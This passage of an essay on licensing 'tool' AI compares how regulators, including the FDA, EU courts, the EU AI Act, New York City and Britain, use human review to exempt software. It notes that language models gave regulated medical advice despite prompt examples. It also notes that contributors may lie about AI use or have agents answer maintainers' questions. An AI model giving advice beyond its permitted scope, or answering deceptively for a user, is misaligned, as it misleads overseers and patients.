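Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, everything in the left-hand column would probably have been a device. At the time, the agency regulated software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list, or a risk score for a specific disease. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought some of the 2022 conditions had no basis in the statute.

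The FDA relaxed its position on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for such a large change. It issued the current version three weeks later. Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third condition, but the FDA now chooses not to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate. The agency can withdraw this leniency, as Gonzalez and Newberger point out. Developers' duties changed because officials reinterpreted the statute's four conditions, which stayed the same.

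A developer first decides for itself whether its software is exempt and doesn't have to apply for the exemption, so the FDA may learn of a mistake only after doctors have started using the product. The government can remove the exemption from a particular function after a comment period if it finds that the function is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

### Language models and the FDA's conditions

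Language models don't reliably meet these conditions. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether two popular models would give the kind of advice that only a regulated device may give. Both readily did so across a range of medical scenarios. In Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, Weissman explains that this happened even when the researchers showed the models examples of answers that would keep them exempt. Such advice was especially common in urgent scenarios. The answers also varied when the researchers repeated each combination of inputs five times. A developer therefore can't rely on a few examples in the prompt to keep a general-purpose model within the exemption.

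The fourth condition is hard to meet even when the model behaves well. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that the basis for a language model's advice is a long series of probabilities that no doctor can usefully inspect. The model's explanation may not reflect how it reached the advice, and its citations may be invented or may not support the claim. A doctor can still check the advice against a guideline, which may be enough to protect her patient, but she then has to do much of the work the software was supposed to save.

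In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on another approach to generative AI in medical devices. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's discussion paper would place each device on one scale for how independently it acts, from giving information to full autonomy, and another for how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. Developers would show a device's competence somewhat as doctors show their own, first through tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, then under real or realistic clinical conditions.

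This would replace a yes-or-no exemption with degrees of scrutiny, and an autonomous device could still reach patients. The FDA is also considering conversations that start by giving the patient information and end by telling them what to do. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asks whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes such advice any less directive. The FDA's paper only requests views, and Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) counts 26 questions in it and no proposed change of policy.

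The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors mainly want the FDA to make developers responsible for the devices' safety and performance, because they think developers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. These groups have an obvious interest in avoiding liability, but their argument still challenges the existing exemption, which assumes that a clinician can evaluate the software's advice for herself.

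### A credit score that counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Read narrowly, the article would let a company avoid these limits by having an employee formally approve each decision.

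The EU Court of Justice rejected a version of this argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's reasoning that if the score were only a preparatory act for the bank's decision, companies could get round Article 22 by dividing the work between them. A rejected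 borrower could then ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, whether SCHUFA has made an automated decision depends on a factual finding about how the bank behaves. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications from people with poor scores. The first refuses 980 of them, while the second asks about savings and income and then refuses 600. SCHUFA has supplied the same product to both and may not know how each bank uses it, but it has probably made automated decisions for the first bank and not for the second.

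According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so the ruling makes the score's provider responsible even if no one complains. The ruling didn't make credit scoring illegal. Michalsons reports that the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether an exemption in German law applied.

A licensing authority that followed the SCHUFA ruling would have to consider how customers used an AI system's advice, so it could not settle the system's classification at the time of sale. The developer might lose its tool licence because of how a customer used the advice.

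### Preparatory tasks under the EU AI Act

Legislators can also exempt work that comes before a decision. Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act frees a system from the Act's high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents
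- improve work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
- detect departures from earlier decisions, such as a teacher's unusual marks, without replacing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating the documents

A system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, even if it does one of these things. For example, a program that ranks 400 job applicants so that a manager reads only the top 20 in some sense prepares the manager's choice, but it also rejects the other 380. Because it profiles the applicants, its provider can't use the exemption. A program that only translated the applications would probably qualify for the exemption, although a bad translation could also lead to someone being rejected.

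As under the FDA's rules, the provider makes the first judgement. It must document its reasons before selling the system and show them to the authorities on request. The high-risk duties haven't taken effect yet, so nobody knows how honestly or accurately providers will classify their own products.

### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City has more experience with self-classification. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and is used "to substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. The employer must have the software independently audited for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

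The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. The law applies if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. An employer that gives a score 40 per cent of the weight, and an interview and experience 30 per cent each, is covered, but it would no longer be covered if it changed those weights to 33, 34 and 33 per cent, a difference few candidates would notice.

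In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found published audits for 18, or about 5 per cent, and notices to candidates for 13. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law by not publishing an audit. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that their managers kept enough discretion to be exempt. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, because an employer that considers itself exempt doesn't have to publish anything.

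The city also had trouble detecting non-compliance. Its consumer department reviewed 32 companies and found one case. The New York State Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and in December 2025 reported at least 17 potential cases.

Licensing would fix part of this problem. If every AI product needed a licence, a missing licence would be evidence of a breach, whereas a missing audit in New York may not be. But this advantage would disappear if developers could declare their own products tools and avoid applying for a licence. Even if every developer had to apply, a definition based on how much weight people give the software would depend on records that the customer controls.

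### Whether people check what software recommends

These exemptions protect people only if somebody reviews the software's output. In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80 per cent of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82 and 46 per cent. Experience helped, but the radiologists often followed wrong suggestions even though they could see the whole image.

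Outside the laboratory, time and incentives affect whether people overrule software. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases. Some said they lacked the time or worried about how their supervisors would react. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

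A low rate of changes doesn't by itself show that people aren't checking. If software is right 99.5 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer will change only one result in 200, which is almost the same rate as a reviewer who looks at nothing. The SCHUFA test has the same weakness, because a bank that investigated every applicant carefully might still refuse nearly everyone with a poor score if the scores were accurate.

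Planted errors, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, are much more informative, because someone who checks properly should catch most of them and someone who approves everything will catch none. An inspector would have to make sure the errors couldn't hurt anybody, which is easier for shop commands than for medical treatment.

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them. He proposed requiring an agency to show that its form of oversight works before it uses the algorithm. The FDA takes a similar but weaker position, noting that some developers may need to test whether clinicians can actually review the basis of a recommendation. A tools-only licence could require such a test for products like configuration B.

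### Vehicles that may drive themselves

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a different approach by letting the government authorise vehicles that pass a self-driving test. To pass, a vehicle must be designed with a feature that lets it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no person is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The safety principles that guide the decision must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

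A car that needs somebody to watch the road therefore fails the test. It can still be sold as a car with driver assistance, but the driver remains responsible. The Act also restricts marketing that could make people think it drives itself. A tools-only licensing rule would allow only the car with the attentive driver. Britain instead lets a company remove the driver if it can show that the vehicle is safe without one.

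The company also takes on the responsibility. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) explains that the manufacturer or software developer, not the person in the driving seat, is criminally liable for how the vehicle drives itself. Insurers pay injured people promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the accident. Interface proposes a similar scheme for AI agents, with five levels of autonomy and more liability for developers as users lose control. This would give developers a reason to keep approval steps effective, since they could not shift all the blame to the user by asking for a nominal approval.

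The government said in 2025 that it expected to complete the scheme in the second half of 2027, so there is little practice to judge. Proving safety will be difficult even for cars. Britain has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle miles, so a company relying on deaths alone would need about 600 million miles without one (3 / (5 × 10⁻⁹)) to be 95 per cent confident that its cars were safer. Regulators can learn faster from near misses and minor collisions, and they can use human driving as a standard. No comparable standard exists for an agent whose tasks might range from moving a database to negotiating a lease.

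### Open-source projects

Volunteers who maintain free software have written their own rules for AI, mostly in the past year. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) classified 281 policies from popular projects and well-known organisations. Of these, 83.3 per cent permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9 per cent forbid it. Two-thirds require a high level of human involvement, such as the contributor reviewing, understanding or testing the code, and 43.4 per cent explicitly make the human contributor accountable for it.

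Some projects also ban fully autonomous agents. Hora and colleagues identified 188 measures against low-quality AI contributions, and about 26 of them (13.8 per cent) are such bans. Even if each came from a different policy, only about 9 per cent of the policies would include one. But a project that requires a person who understands the code already excludes most unsupervised agents without having to define them.

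The projects are mainly protecting their reviewers' time. An agent can submit more changes in an afternoon than a few volunteers can read in a week, and many look plausible until somebody examines them. Maintainers usually can't verify how a contributor used AI. Nearly half of the policies require disclosure, but a contributor can lie, or have an agent answer questions about the code. The most common countermeasure is to close suspicious submissions quickly, and the second most common is to ban the people who send them.

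A volunteer project can work this way because its mistakes do little harm. If a maintainer wrongly rejects a good contribution, its author can submit it elsewhere or make a private copy of the project. A licensing authority with the same suspicion would need much better evidence to refuse a company's product. The projects can also correct their rules quickly. Of 92 files devoted to AI policy, 84 were created in 2026, and about half of the 92 have already been revised.

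### What carries over to general-purpose AI

Apart from the open-source policies, these rules start from a stated use, such as lending money, hiring people or driving a car, so the regulator can ask what a competent person would do and who would be hurt by a mistake. A general-purpose model has no single use. A doctor may ask it to summarise a guideline, which the FDA would probably not regulate. If she then asks what to do for a patient who has just collapsed, the same model would be giving the kind of advice that the agency regulates.

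The FDA's practice of regulating separate functions within one product could still be useful. A developer could get a tool licence for an assistant that summarises records and a different licence for one that orders treatment, even if both used the same model. As with Drexler's services, the limits would have to be in the surrounding software, because the Penn results suggest that instructions alone won't keep the model to one function.

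Letting developers classify their own systems would work less well for licensing tool AI. A bank can reconsider a wrongly refused loan, and a hospital can withdraw a bad program after the first reports of harm. But a regulator who shared Aguirre's and Cohen's concern about irreversible mistakes couldn't wait to find out that a developer had misclassified a system.

The condition about independent review is easier to apply to AI licensing. The FDA's exemption applies only when the user is a health professional. Software that gives the same recommendations to patients is still a device, although the agency doesn't enforce the rules for every such product. The online shop's owner is more like a patient than a health professional, since she can't tell whether a database command is safe. So Configuration B might qualify as a tool when a hosting company's engineers use it, but not when its developer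 sells it to her.
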